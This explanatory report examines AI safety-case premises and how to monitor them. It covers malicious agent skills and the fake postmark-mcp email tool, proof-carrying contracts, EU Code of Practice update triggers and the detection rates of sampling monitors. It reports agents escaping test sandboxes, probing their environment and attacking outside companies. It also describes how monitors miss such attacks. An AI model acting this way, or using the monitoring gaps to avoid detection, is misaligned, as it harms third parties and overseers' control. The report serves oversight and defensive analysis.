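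OpenClaw's maintainers then arranged for VirusTotal to scan every skill. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) explains that ClawHub automatically approves skills rated benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. OpenClaw also has active skills rescanned daily in case a clean one turns malicious, but calls the scanning "not a silver bullet". Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that ClawHub has removed the skills from the early campaigns or marked them as malicious.

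A clean scan is still weak evidence. By June ClawHub was showing results from three scanners, which disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills they all covered. Xiong and Zhang had two people judge a sample of 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The best scanner caught 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed a closer look, and the worst caught 22%. The reviewers would have flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. The sample came from just 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly, so these rates may not hold for the whole registry.

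A flag doesn't mean a skill is malicious. *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (2026) found suspicious or malicious labels on more than 30% of the skills it collected, but most of those labels were probably "suspicious". In Xiong and Zhang's data, one scanner labeled 22,862 skills suspicious and only one malicious.

### A tool that changed after approval

In September 2025 an impostor used the name of Postmark, a real email service, to publish an email tool for agents called postmark-mcp. Postmark said the impostor built trust over 15 versions and then, in version 1.0.16, made the tool secretly copy users' emails to an outside server. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the harmful version to 17 September, so the tool's good reputation came from two days of clean behaviour and Postmark's name.

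Koi Security discovered the change. A public database of software vulnerabilities recorded it on 26 September, nine days after the harmful version appeared (OSV, *MAL-2025-47604*, 2025). According to Paubox, an email company, people had downloaded the package 1,643 times before it was deleted from npm, a public site for JavaScript software. Some of them probably downloaded an earlier version and never updated, so the figure isn't a count of victims. Deleting the package from npm didn't affect existing copies, which users had to remove themselves (The Stack, *postmark mcp dupe was quietly sending emails to a third party*).

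Someone who tested and approved version 1.0.15 would have been right about that version. A nightly comparison of tool names would have caught the page fetcher in the support-agent example, but it would have missed this change because the tool's name stayed the same. A better premise monitor would compare a digital fingerprint of the tool's code with the one recorded at approval and trigger a new review if they differed.

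Fingerprints work for tools that run on the user's own computer. Many MCP servers run elsewhere, and their owners can change the code without sending the user anything to compare. For those servers, the operator has to monitor what the tool does. With an email tool, the operator could compare the recipients in the mail service's log with those the agent specified. For postmark-mcp, this comparison would have shown an extra address on the first message.

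Honest owners can also break skills by changing the software those skills depend on. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* describes a redesign of OpenClaw's core, carried out with AI coding tools, that stopped large numbers of skills from working. The project had no versioned interface, which would have given skill authors a fixed set of connection rules to rely on until they chose to move to a newer set. A broken skill is usually a nuisance, but it becomes a safety problem if the safety case relied on that skill, for instance to ask the user before making a payment.

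### Two harmless tools

Suppose a reviewer approves a tool that reads private files. It can't send anything, so whatever it reads stays on the computer. A month later, another reviewer approves a tool that sends messages. It can't open files, so it seems able to send only what the user dictates. Each tool is harmless alone, but an agent with both can read a salary list and put it in a message to a customer. The tools don't need to be connected, because the model receives the first tool's result and writes the second tool's input. This could happen by mistake if somebody asks the agent to send a customer "the latest figures".

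Each approval relied on a closed-world assumption, that the agent had no tool of the other kind. To check this for every pair of $n$ tools, reviewers would have to look at

$$\binom{n}{2} = \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

combinations. Five tools make 10 pairs and 50 tools make 1,225, so ten times as many tools need more than 120 times as many checks. The fifty-first tool adds another 50. Some problems might need three tools, and 50 tools make 19,600 sets of three.

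Reviewers can reduce the work by labeling each tool according to whether it can read private data and whether it can send data out. For 50 tools, that takes 100 judgments instead of 1,225 pairwise checks. If eight tools only read private data, six only send data out, and the rest do neither, just 48 pairs need attention. But a tool that runs shell commands can often do both. The text on ClawHub suggests that 58% of skills can run such commands. At that rate, 1,015 of the 1,225 pairs among an agent's 50 skills would include at least one such skill.

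A cruder rule would block outgoing messages once the agent has read a private file in the same session. This would prevent the salary leak, but it would also stop users from deliberately sending a file to a colleague.

### Notes that outlast the session

The rule also fails if the agent has memory. It can read the salary list on Monday and save a note about it, then use the note in a message on Tuesday without opening a private file that day.

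Memory can also change how an agent behaves. For example, an agent that handles refunds might have to ask a supervisor before paying more than £200. On a busy day the supervisor tells it to go ahead without asking, and it saves this as a general rule. The agent now pays refunds of any size, although its model, tools and written instructions haven't changed since approval.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers a deeper change, in which the model's weights keep updating as it learns from users. In one scenario, a coding assistant passes its safety tests and then learns from thousands of conversations that people who object to a refusal usually have a legitimate reason. It refuses less and less, although nobody has attacked it. The test results then no longer describe the model in use.

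The Oxford analysis excludes stored notes. An operator can delete a bad note, but nobody knows how to reliably remove one bad habit from a model's weights. The analysis also acknowledges that, as of January 2026, frontier models were not learning continuously from users at scale. Notes are therefore the more immediate problem for existing agents. The same argument applies to notes, since a test of the refund agent with an empty memory doesn't show what it will do with six months of notes.

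The 2026 Singapore Consensus covers accumulated memory under a principle called runtime assurance, which means that an agent's memory and behavior should continue to satisfy the properties that testers checked before approval. It recommends that developers validate new information before an agent saves it to long-term memory, and keep earlier copies of the memory so that operators can restore them. Companies that deploy agents should decide what an agent may retain and when a person must intervene. Cloud platforms should keep sessions separate and clear each one when it ends.

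These measures make a bad note less likely, but someone still has to test the refund agent with its current notes to see whether it still asks its supervisor. The company could do this every week on a copy of the agent, then discard the copy so that the agent doesn't learn from the test. According to the Oxford analysis, a system that learns from its tests may learn to pass them without becoming safer.

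If each of 2,000 customers has an agent with its own notes, the company has 2,000 different agents to check. If it tests 100 of them at random and none fails, it can be 95% confident only that fewer than 60 of the 2,000 have a bad note. The company could test more agents, or search all the notes for mentions of approval.

Researchers have paid little attention to whether evidence about an agent stays valid as the agent and its surroundings change. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers on validating AI agents and put only 14 under temporal validity, the category for this question, compared with 105 under behaviour. The Oxford analysis suggests drift bounds, which limit how far a model may move from its tested state before it must be evaluated again, but says nobody has fully developed them.

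### A proof for every action

An agent whose memory changes daily would be easier to approve if the safety argument didn't depend on the agent. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) constructs such an argument. The people who want a job done write a formal contract with clauses that must hold at every moment. The agent works inside a sandbox called the Airlock, which is its only route to the tools. With each tool call, the agent has to supply a mathematical proof that the call can't break the contract. The Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if it is correct. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, which may be hard.

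In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights and obtain a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000 including fees, send the family's passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The agent reads an email with instructions to send the passport to another address, and tries to do so. The Airlock rejects the call because no valid proof exists, so it doesn't have to recognise the email as an attack.

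Each tool comes with a model of what it might do. Let $C(s)$ mean that state $s$ satisfies the contract, and let $D(s,s')$ mean that, according to the model, a call starting in state $s$ could lead to state $s'$. The agent has to prove

$$\forall s' \; \big( D(s,s') \Rightarrow C(s') \big)$$

for every permitted starting state that is consistent with what it can see, allowing for changes while the Airlock checks the proof. Suppose the agent has committed €1,700 and wants a room that costs at most €280 including fees. The total can't exceed €1,980, so a proof exists. If the hotel might add a €50 fee on top, the total could reach €2,030, and no proof exists even if the hotel rarely charges the fee.

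The agent must also prove that the model includes at least one outcome for the call. Without this requirement, a call that the model doesn't cover would pass automatically, because it would have no listed outcomes that could break the contract.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that, under seven assumptions, the protection described in the contract holds from the moment the contract starts until it closes. It holds for every agent and every sequence of requests, even if the agent is malicious or has saved any number of bad notes. They have checked the formal results in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. If a contract required a recorded approval for refunds above £200, the refund agent couldn't pay one without that approval, whatever was in its memory.

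The contract also limits outcomes instead of pairs of tools, so a clause about who may receive the passport applies to any combination of calls. This clause is fairly simple to enforce in the travel example because the passport's contents never reach the agent. It is harder to enforce a similar clause for a salary list that the agent has read. To be safe, the model of the messaging tool might have to treat every later message as possibly containing the list, which would block many harmless messages.

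### What the proof assumes

None of the seven assumptions concerns the agent's intentions. Three are about the machinery: the checker accepts only valid proofs, the Airlock follows its specified procedure, and its own control routine starts the contract in a permitted state and keeps it there between calls. The other four connect the proof to the tools and the outside world:

- *Isolation.* The agent can affect the protected system only through the Airlock. OpenAI's shared package service broke a premise of this kind.
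- *Coverage.* Each tool's model includes everything that could happen to the recorded state during a call, including changes that other people cause.
- *Fidelity.* The Airlock's records remain true of the world. If a record means that a hotel is still holding a room, a cancellation makes it false even though the record hasn't changed.
- *Adequacy.* If the records satisfy the contract, the people involved have the protection they wanted.

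Coverage is itself a closed-world assumption, since the Airlock treats any outcome missing from the model as impossible. For example, a reasonable model of an email tool would include only two outcomes, that a message reaches its named recipient or that it fails to arrive. Version 1.0.16 of the fake Postmark tool also sent a copy elsewhere. An agent could have supplied a correct proof, the Airlock would have run the call, and the email would have leaked. The parties can verify the Airlock's software before they sign. That check could expose altered code inside the Airlock, but not a change on somebody else's server.

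Adding tools also requires new checks. Ciliberto and colleagues package tools, models and proofs into reusable modules. Developers can combine these without proving everything again, but must check that using one module doesn't cause changes that another module's model rules out. For example, a shop may charge for an earlier purchase while the agent is booking a hotel, so the payment module has to allow for that. Each pair of modules needs checking in both directions, because whether payments affect bookings is a separate question from whether bookings affect payments. Fifty modules with one tool each would therefore need 2,450 checks, though many would probably be trivial.

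### Who answers for the assumptions

Ciliberto and colleagues propose recording how the parties deal with each condition that the guarantee depends on. The parties can prove the condition from more basic ones, make a named party responsible for it, reduce the risk through testing or monitoring, or agree to accept the risk. The company that runs the Airlock would be responsible for isolation, and a booking service for giving only the kinds of response that its specification allows. Whoever writes and operates the receiving software would be responsible for recording those responses correctly, and the hotel for keeping the room.

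The result, which they call an assurance case, resembles a safety case. Each branch ends with a responsible party or an accepted risk. If a payment company changes its access rules, reviewers can trace which contracts relied on the old ones. Before signing, the parties can agree on what happens if an assumption fails, such as a refund from money set aside in advance. Ciliberto and colleagues note that a promise to take responsibility for a failure doesn't replace evidence that the service stays within its limits. A refund can't make a leaked email private again, and a malicious provider, such as the impostor behind postmark-mcp, could have signed the same promise.

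Even if every service behaves as modeled, the contract may specify the wrong thing. A travel contract could require a flight and a hotel without requiring their dates to match, so the agent could prove that every booking was allowed and still arrange a useless trip. A contract can also protect the people who signed it while harming others. And if the agent's model runs on an outside company's computers, that company receives whatever the agent reads, even when the Airlock checks every tool call.

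It isn't yet clear how practical the method is, because Ciliberto and colleagues haven't tested whether agents can find the necessary proofs with the time and computing power available in everyday work. An agent that can't find one is safe but gets nothing done, so they want future tests to report completed tasks alongside violations and rejected calls. Their own proof covers only one agent under one contract. They leave agents that share resources to a second paper, so the proof doesn't apply to groups like the one that broke into Hugging Face.

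## The European Code of Practice and its rules for reopening a risk assessment

Since August 2025, EU law has required developers of the most advanced AI models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are risks of harm large enough to affect society as a whole. Developers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). A developer that follows its Safety and Security chapter has to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what would make that reasoning no longer hold. This amounts to stating the premises a safety case depends on and the triggers for revisiting it.

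### What goes into a Model Report

Before putting a model on the EU market, the developer writes a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report must include a detailed justification for accepting the risks and list the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also explain the developer's assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other software.

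The justification has to include a safety margin to allow for later improvements in the model, tests that understate its abilities, and safeguards that someone bypasses or disables. The developer also has to describe each version of the model in use and how the versions' safeguards differ. This requirement would cover the version without biology classifiers that Anthropic's contractors used.

The Code requires every developer to cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large groups or powerful people. Developers also have to look for other risks, and the Code describes its list of possible sources of risk as non-exhaustive. In this respect the Code avoids a closed-world assumption.

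### When the developer has to update it

A developer must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has been "materially undermined". The Code gives five examples:

- One of the conditions listed in the report has come about.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances (what it is in a position to do) have changed materially or will do so, for example because it has more tools or further training.
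- People are using the model in materially different ways, or it has become part of different software.
- A serious incident or a near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New evidence suggests that the assessment was materially wrong, perhaps because the tests don't reflect real use.

Because these examples apply whatever the developer wrote, leaving an inconvenient condition out of the report doesn't remove the duty to update the report. The developer has to redo the full risk assessment and record what changed and why. It can reuse parts that are still appropriate.

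| Event | What the developer must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| It deliberately changes a model on the market | Reassess the risks and update the report | Before releasing the change |
| It learns of another reason to update | Reassess the risks and update the report | Within "a reasonable amount of time" |
| The model is among its most capable on the market | Send the AI Office an updated report | At least every six months, with exceptions |
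| It approves an updated report | Give the AI Office access | Within five business days |
| Its model contributes to serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Send a first incident report | Two days after learning of the model's role |
| Its model contributes to a serious cybersecurity breach | Send a first incident report | Five days after learning of the model's role |
| Its model contributes to a death | Send a first incident report | Ten days after learning of the model's role |
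| Its model contributes to other serious harm, such as damage to health or property | Send a first incident report | Fifteen days after learning of the model's role |

Several of these deadlines depend on what the developer knows. Anthropic's earliest known break-in happened in January 2026, but its staff didn't find it until August, so a five-day deadline would have started seven months late.

The six-month update is meant to catch what developers miss, but a developer can skip it if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances haven't changed since the last report, or if a more capable model is due within a month. A developer that hasn't noticed a change may therefore think it doesn't have to look for one. The first exception also doesn't mention changes in how the model is used. If customers have gone from using the model for homework help to using it to run company networks, the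 changed-use trigger applies, but the six-month update may not be required.

### A chat model gets a browser and a payment tool

Suppose a developer's Model Report covers a model that can only chat. The report lists "the model can take actions online" among the conditions that would undermine its justification. The product team then decides to give the model a browser and a payment tool so it can shop for users.

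The listed condition has occurred. The model has new tools, which the Code names as a change in affordances, and its use will change too. These tools could undermine the argument about systemic risk, not through mistaken purchases, but because a browser gives the model a route to other people's computers. With a payment tool, it could also rent a server or buy the kind of phone number that Claude Mythos 5 couldn't pay for during its attack on PyPI. Unless the developer limits the tools tightly, for instance by having the user approve each purchase and each site, it should treat the change as material.

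The product team knows about the change because the team is making it. The Code suggests that executives who run research or products should also be responsible for the risks these create, and that a separate executive should monitor how well the company manages those risks. In this example, the head of product would have to start the reassessment, and the chief risk officer would have to step in otherwise. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies how to divide these duties in practice as the part of the commitment that most needs clarification, and provides a checklist.

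The developer has to finish the new assessment and the updated report before it launches the tools, but the AI Office may not see the report or have a chance to object until after the launch. If the developer approves the update on a Thursday and launches the following Monday, the five business days for sending the report run until the Thursday after the launch. If the AI Office agrees that the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can take up to 15 more business days, provided that it sends an interim report without delay.

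If a customer connects the tools instead, the developer hasn't made a deliberate change, and the deadline is a reasonable time after it finds out. The Code requires monitoring after release and suggests methods such as watching public software repositories and privacy-preserving analysis of usage data. One useful premise monitor would be the share of requests that offer the model a tool for spending money. The developer could usually count these requests on its own servers, because the model has to receive a description of each tool.

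Under the European Code of Practice, a risk assessment should cover software into which people may foreseeably integrate the model. A developer that sells access and lets customers add their own tools can't reasonably assume that the model will only chat. Before the first sale, it should assess the model with such tools, for example a browser and a payment tool, even if its own app has neither.

### Signatories and enforcement

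CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter's minimum standard far beyond current industry practice, and expects it to improve safety if enough developers adopt it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. X signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to comply with the AI Act, the law behind the Code, but can show that it does so in another way.

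On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test models, order developers to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It still prefers to discuss problems with developers first, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how the Commission tests models and conducts cases that could end in a fine.

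The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the requests to developers of the most advanced models cover security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of use. One question is whether models run in environments that they can't break out of, a premise that failed at OpenAI.

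OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about their break-ins, but the Office found these insufficient. In November it asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how they had changed their risk assessments since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

It isn't settled whether the AI Act applies to models that escape from tests, a question these incidents have raised (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research also covers testing. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that developers had to report the Hugging Face breach but might not have to report future incidents. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the breach.

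Model Reports also don't fit a case like this well. Developers write them for models they put on the market, and OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the attack. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling, was involved too, and a serious incident is one of the Code's grounds for updating a released model's report.

Later legislation does not appear to have changed these duties. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, postponed the separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. It also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions no change to the rules for general-purpose models, and enforcement of those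 rules began on schedule.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether the triggers are working. Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports, but the Code lets a developer send its Model Report to the AI Office privately. The developer must publish a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds limited visibility into how developers respond to new findings about biological risk, before and after release.

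### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 is clearer than the Code about models that a company uses only internally, but it requires less incident reporting. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. Each violation of that framework can bring a penalty of up to $1 million, whereas a company with a turnover of €10 billion could face an EU fine of €300 million. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that three of the law's four categories of reportable incident require actual harm, such as injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They doubt that the Hugging Face breach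 clearly meets all of these conditions. They also object that a developer may need to investigate an incident before it knows whether the incident qualifies, even though the purpose of reporting is to produce that information. Under the Code, a serious cybersecurity breach is enough to require a report.

### Developers as judges of their own triggers

Most triggers in the Code depend on whether a change is "material", and the developer decides this first. Developers' safety frameworks give some reason to worry about how they will use this discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the civil-society organisation SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%.

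Most of the frameworks scored close to zero on finding unknown risks. They focused on fixed categories such as cyberattacks and biological weapons and had no process for detecting other threats. This comes close to assuming that unlisted hazards don't exist. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept, often because they used words like "severe" without a way to measure them. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, so at many companies it was unclear who would notice if the product team missed a trigger.

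The study scored written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. SaferAI also accepts that low scores may be natural in a young field. But a company that combined the best practice from each of the twelve companies would have scored 54%. Much of the gap therefore isn't due to missing science.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that developers make important choices about what "safe" means and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as choices. That is somewhat overstated for companies that signed the Code, since they must keep records of key risk decisions and show them to the AI Office on request. A more practical criticism, from an open letter that Uuk summarises, is that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. The letter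 calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

A written condition makes verification much easier. If the company states in the shopping model's report that the justification fails once the model can take actions online, the AI Office can compare the report with the company's product announcement. Without that condition, the office would have to show that the risk had grown, which could take months of testing. This difference matters because the AI safety team is small, with 38 people in July 2026, according to Soares.

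The developer words these conditions, however, and has an incentive to keep them vague. An outsider can check "the model can spend money without a user's approval", but can't check "the risk increases materially" without repeating the analysis. The AI Office could challenge vague conditions when it first receives a report, before it has to decide whether any have been met.

Even a precise condition is hard for outsiders to check when the change happens inside the company. No product announcement would have mentioned the employee's agent that ran unmonitored on Anthropic's sensitive cluster. To learn of a change like that, the AI Office has to ask the right question or hear from someone at the company, perhaps through the Office's confidential whistleblower channel.

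## What the cases share and how premises can be monitored

The European Code of Practice requires developers to update a risk assessment when they have grounds to believe it no longer holds. This requirement works only if someone notices those grounds. This table compares ten of the failures so far.

| Case | Premise | Written down? | How it failed | Who noticed | Time to notice | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
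| Waymo, school buses | The bus-avoidance feature stays safe after a software update | Not publicly | Vehicles drove past stopped buses | Waymo's field monitoring | About a week after the update reached most vehicles | Software fix and recall |
| Waymo, power cut | Requests for remote help are rare and mostly independent | Not publicly | Too many vehicles asked at once | City dispatchers, among others | Hours | Waymo can tell its fleet about an outage |
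| OpenAI, inability claim | Models are below High capability in cybersecurity | Yes | GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three test thresholds | OpenAI's testers | Before release | OpenAI relied on safeguards instead |
| Anthropic, risk reports | No single release brings a dramatic jump in capability | Yes | Mythos Preview was such a jump | Anthropic | By launch | Higher risk rating |
| OpenAI, test sandbox | Agents use the package service only to install software | Apparently not | Agents stored other files there, then messages | An OpenAI team | About five weeks | Little until July, when OpenAI cut off the sandboxes |
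| Anthropic, hacking exercises | Test machines are offline | Yes, in the prompts | It was false from the start | Anthropic, after OpenAI disclosed its breach | About six months | Testers confirm isolation before every evaluation |
| AISI, tests with internet access | Agents leave third parties alone | Assessed for earlier models | A newer model attacked outsiders | AISI's security team | About three days | Testers must justify open internet access |
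| Anthropic, misuse classifiers | Classifiers cover everyone who might misuse the model | Partly | A setting exempted 50,000 contractors | Anthropic, possibly after a tip | Eleven months | Anthropic closed the gap and raised its risk estimate |
| Anthropic, restricted release | Only approved organisations can reach Mythos Preview | As a partner list | Contractors obtained a key | An outside tipster | About two weeks | Anthropic cut off access |
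| Fake Postmark tool | The tool works as it did at approval | Left to each user | A new version copied emails to an outsider | Koi Security | At most nine days | The package disappeared from npm |

The two longest delays concerned premises that Anthropic could have checked in minutes. Premises about a model's capabilities are much harder to check, yet both developers caught the failures of these premises by launch because they test every new model anyway. The delay seems to depend less on how hard a premise is to check than on whether anybody has a routine reason to check it.

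Anthropic's prompts stated that the test machines were offline, but writing this premise down wasn't enough, because nobody checked it for months. The sample of cases is small and skewed, since it includes only failures that became public. Including failures that nobody has noticed yet would make the typical delay before discovery longer.

### Premises a developer can and can't observe

A developer can observe all of its own network routes, tool lists, access keys and software settings, without sampling or interpretation. For example, it can check directly whether a connection left the test machine.

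A developer can't observe what a user intends, what tools an attacker has built in private, or how capable a rival's unreleased model is. It sees only indirect evidence of these, often after the premise has failed. Open-weight models are a partial exception because the developer can download and test them. The goals of the developer's own model are also hard to observe, since the developer sees how the model behaves in tests but has to infer how it will behave elsewhere.

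A developer can sometimes replace a premise it can't observe with one it can. Instead of assuming that its users mean no harm, it can assume that it bans any account within a day of the account's third confirmed harmful request, which is easy to monitor. The developer then has to argue that a misuser needs more than three requests. That argument still depends on what attackers are like, but it is narrower, and a red team can test part of it.

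All of this requires a list of premises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that one developer acknowledges that safety cases depend on many assumptions but doesn't list them in its framework. The review also suggests that developers examine some premises behind automated monitoring, such as that a model's written reasoning reflects its real reasoning and that the monitor won't collude with the model. Both are difficult to observe, so a monitor can itself depend on premises that need margins.

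### Signposts and leading indicators

Military planners had a similar problem, because a plan can depend on allies or enemies whose behaviour the planners can't control. James Dewar and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, developed a method for the US Army, which Dewar later described in *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002). An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force significant changes to the plan, and vulnerable if plausible events could make it fail within the plan's lifetime. For assumptions that are both, planners choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that show an assumption is becoming more or less vulnerable. They also plan shaping actions, which help keep the assumption true, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

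Testing each new open-weight model provides a signpost for the premise that attackers have no model as good as Mythos Preview. Making it harder for competitors to copy the model from its answers is a shaping action. Project Glasswing is largely a hedging action, because it lets partners fix their software before the premise fails.

Nancy Leveson of MIT brought these ideas into safety engineering in *A systems approach to risk management through leading safety indicators* (2015). A leading indicator is a warning sign that appears before an accident. Companies had mostly looked for general indicators that would work at any plant, such as maintenance backlogs or minor injuries. Leveson argued that useful indicators come from the assumptions that a particular system's safety depends on, and should show when an assumption has failed or is becoming dangerously weak. Makers of automated vehicles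 later tied their safety performance indicators to claims in much the same way.

Leveson also advised against choosing what to monitor by estimating how likely each assumption is to fail, because people tend to underestimate risks they haven't seen. It is better to ask whether the assumption could fail at all. For example, the assumption that the test machines are offline might well have come last on a list ranked by likelihood of failure.

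### Building a premise monitor

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety methods for robots and other AI systems with physical bodies, lists what developers should specify for each condition they monitor. They need the assumption itself, a signal and how often it updates, a threshold, a response with a deadline, and someone with the authority to confirm or resolve the problem. Here are two examples with invented thresholds and deadlines:

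| | A premise the developer can observe | A premise it can't fully observe |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | Test machines can reach only the model | Attackers have no model as capable as our restricted one |
| Signal | Other outgoing connections, counted every minute at the network gateway | Scores on our hardest cyber tests, for each major open-weight release |
| Threshold | One connection | The score at which we restricted our own model |
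| Response and deadline | Pause the run within five minutes | Revise every claim that relies on the premise within two weeks |
| Responsible person | A security engineer who isn't running the test | The named owner of the safety case |

The deadline depends on how quickly harm can follow. An agent can break into a company in an afternoon, so a weekly report on network traffic would be nearly useless. It also matters that the security engineer isn't running the test, because whoever runs it wants results. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* allows the developer, a cloud platform or a separate operator to run this independent monitoring.

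Thresholds can miss a slow decline. The robotics survey recommends also tracking trends, such as more frequent replanning or safety-filter interventions, even if no single event counts as a failure. In the OpenAI training run where agents probed their surroundings more and more, a weekly count of probes might have shown the trend well before anyone had to decide whether a particular probe was serious.

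Monitors can also fail. The survey lists incomplete coverage, stale information, wrong thresholds, interruptions and too many alerts, and recommends that developers specify what happens in each case. On a dashboard that shows only violations, a monitor that isn't running looks the same as good behaviour, as on Anthropic's contractor platforms. The monitor in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) can also return "inconclusive". It responds to a violation by pausing the agent, undoing the action or alerting a person, and it counts inconclusive results separately. A platform that has sent no data for a day should be marked inconclusive rather than clean.

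Even three possible results are rather crude. *CUBICS* (2026) points out that most runtime monitors report whether a system has broken a constraint but not how confident anyone should be about the chance of failure. It may also be unclear whether the constraint applies, such as when a vehicle's sensors can't tell whether it is raining.

An alarm also has to reach the safety argument, which didn't happen at OpenAI in June and July. Mirto and colleagues found a similar gap in most papers on monitoring, which describe a local safeguard without connecting what it detects to the wider evidence for safety. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of how companies run machine-learning systems, describes two exceptions. One project connects monitoring to certification, so that a change in operating conditions can trigger a new safety evaluation. A medical imaging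 programme, ACR Assess-AI, collects monitoring results from many healthcare facilities and has experts review them and follow up.

### What sampling can catch

It is possible to count every network connection, but people can't read everything an agent writes, so developers often review a sample. Anthropic's first search found six break-ins in 141,006 runs. If reviewers had read a random fraction $f$ of those runs and recognised every break-in they saw, their chance of finding at least one would have been about

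$$1-(1-f)^6$$

Reading 1% of the runs gives reviewers a 6% chance of catching at least one break-in, and reading 10% gives them a 47% chance. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 39%, or some 55,000 runs. At half an hour per run, which is optimistic for runs with over a thousand actions, one person would need more than 14 years. If reviewers recognised only half of the break-ins they read, they would have to read 79% of the runs for the same chance.

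Sampling single actions instead of whole runs makes a sample much more likely to include part of an attack, but a single action may look harmless out of context. Claude Mythos 5's attack took almost 1,900 actions, so a random 0.2% sample of actions has a 98% chance of including at least one of them. But Anthropic's older monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions in that run, so the chance that at least one action would be both sampled and flagged is only about 4%.

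An imperfect automatic monitor that covers every run can do better than careful people who read a sample. Suppose a monitor performed as well as Anthropic's supervising model did in its early trial, catching half of the break-ins and raising false alarms on about 0.1% of ordinary runs. It would catch three of the six break-ins on average, and if its misses were independent, it would have a 98% chance of catching at least one. The misses probably wouldn't be independent, because four of the six runs involved the same model attacking the same company, and a monitor that missed one of these might miss them all.

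This monitor would also raise about 141 false alarms, or 47 for every real one. Reviewing all 144 alarms at half an hour each takes 72 hours, which a small team can manage. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the team would get about 1,410 false alarms and need more than 700 hours to review them. People who have dismissed hundreds of alarms in a row may well dismiss the next one too quickly.

Counting connections would have been enough to check the premise that the tests were offline. Sampling makes more sense for premises about behaviour, such as that agents stay within their task, because somebody has to judge what an action meant.

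### The weakest link

Good evidence about one premise can't make up for missing evidence about another. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, turn this into a rule for deciding what a test environment can establish. They grade its evidence on fifteen dimensions, including how well it contains the system, how much it records, and whether someone else could repeat the experiment. The grades are Absent, Weak, Moderate and Strong, and unclear evidence counts as Absent. For a claim $D$, reviewers pick out the dimensions whose failure would be enough to invalidate the argument, written $\mathrm{Rel}(D)$. If $e(d)$ is the grade for dimension $d$, the strongest claim they can accept is

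$$\mathcal{L}(D)=\min_{d\in \mathrm{Rel}(D)} e(d)$$

One example concerns agents that do well in WebArena and ToolSandbox, two test environments with practice websites and tools. Complete records and repeatable tests can both be graded Strong. But the claim that an agent would be safe with access to real accounts is graded Absent, because there is no evidence that permission checks would contain it. The test results can still support the narrower claim that the agent completes tasks with the practice tools.

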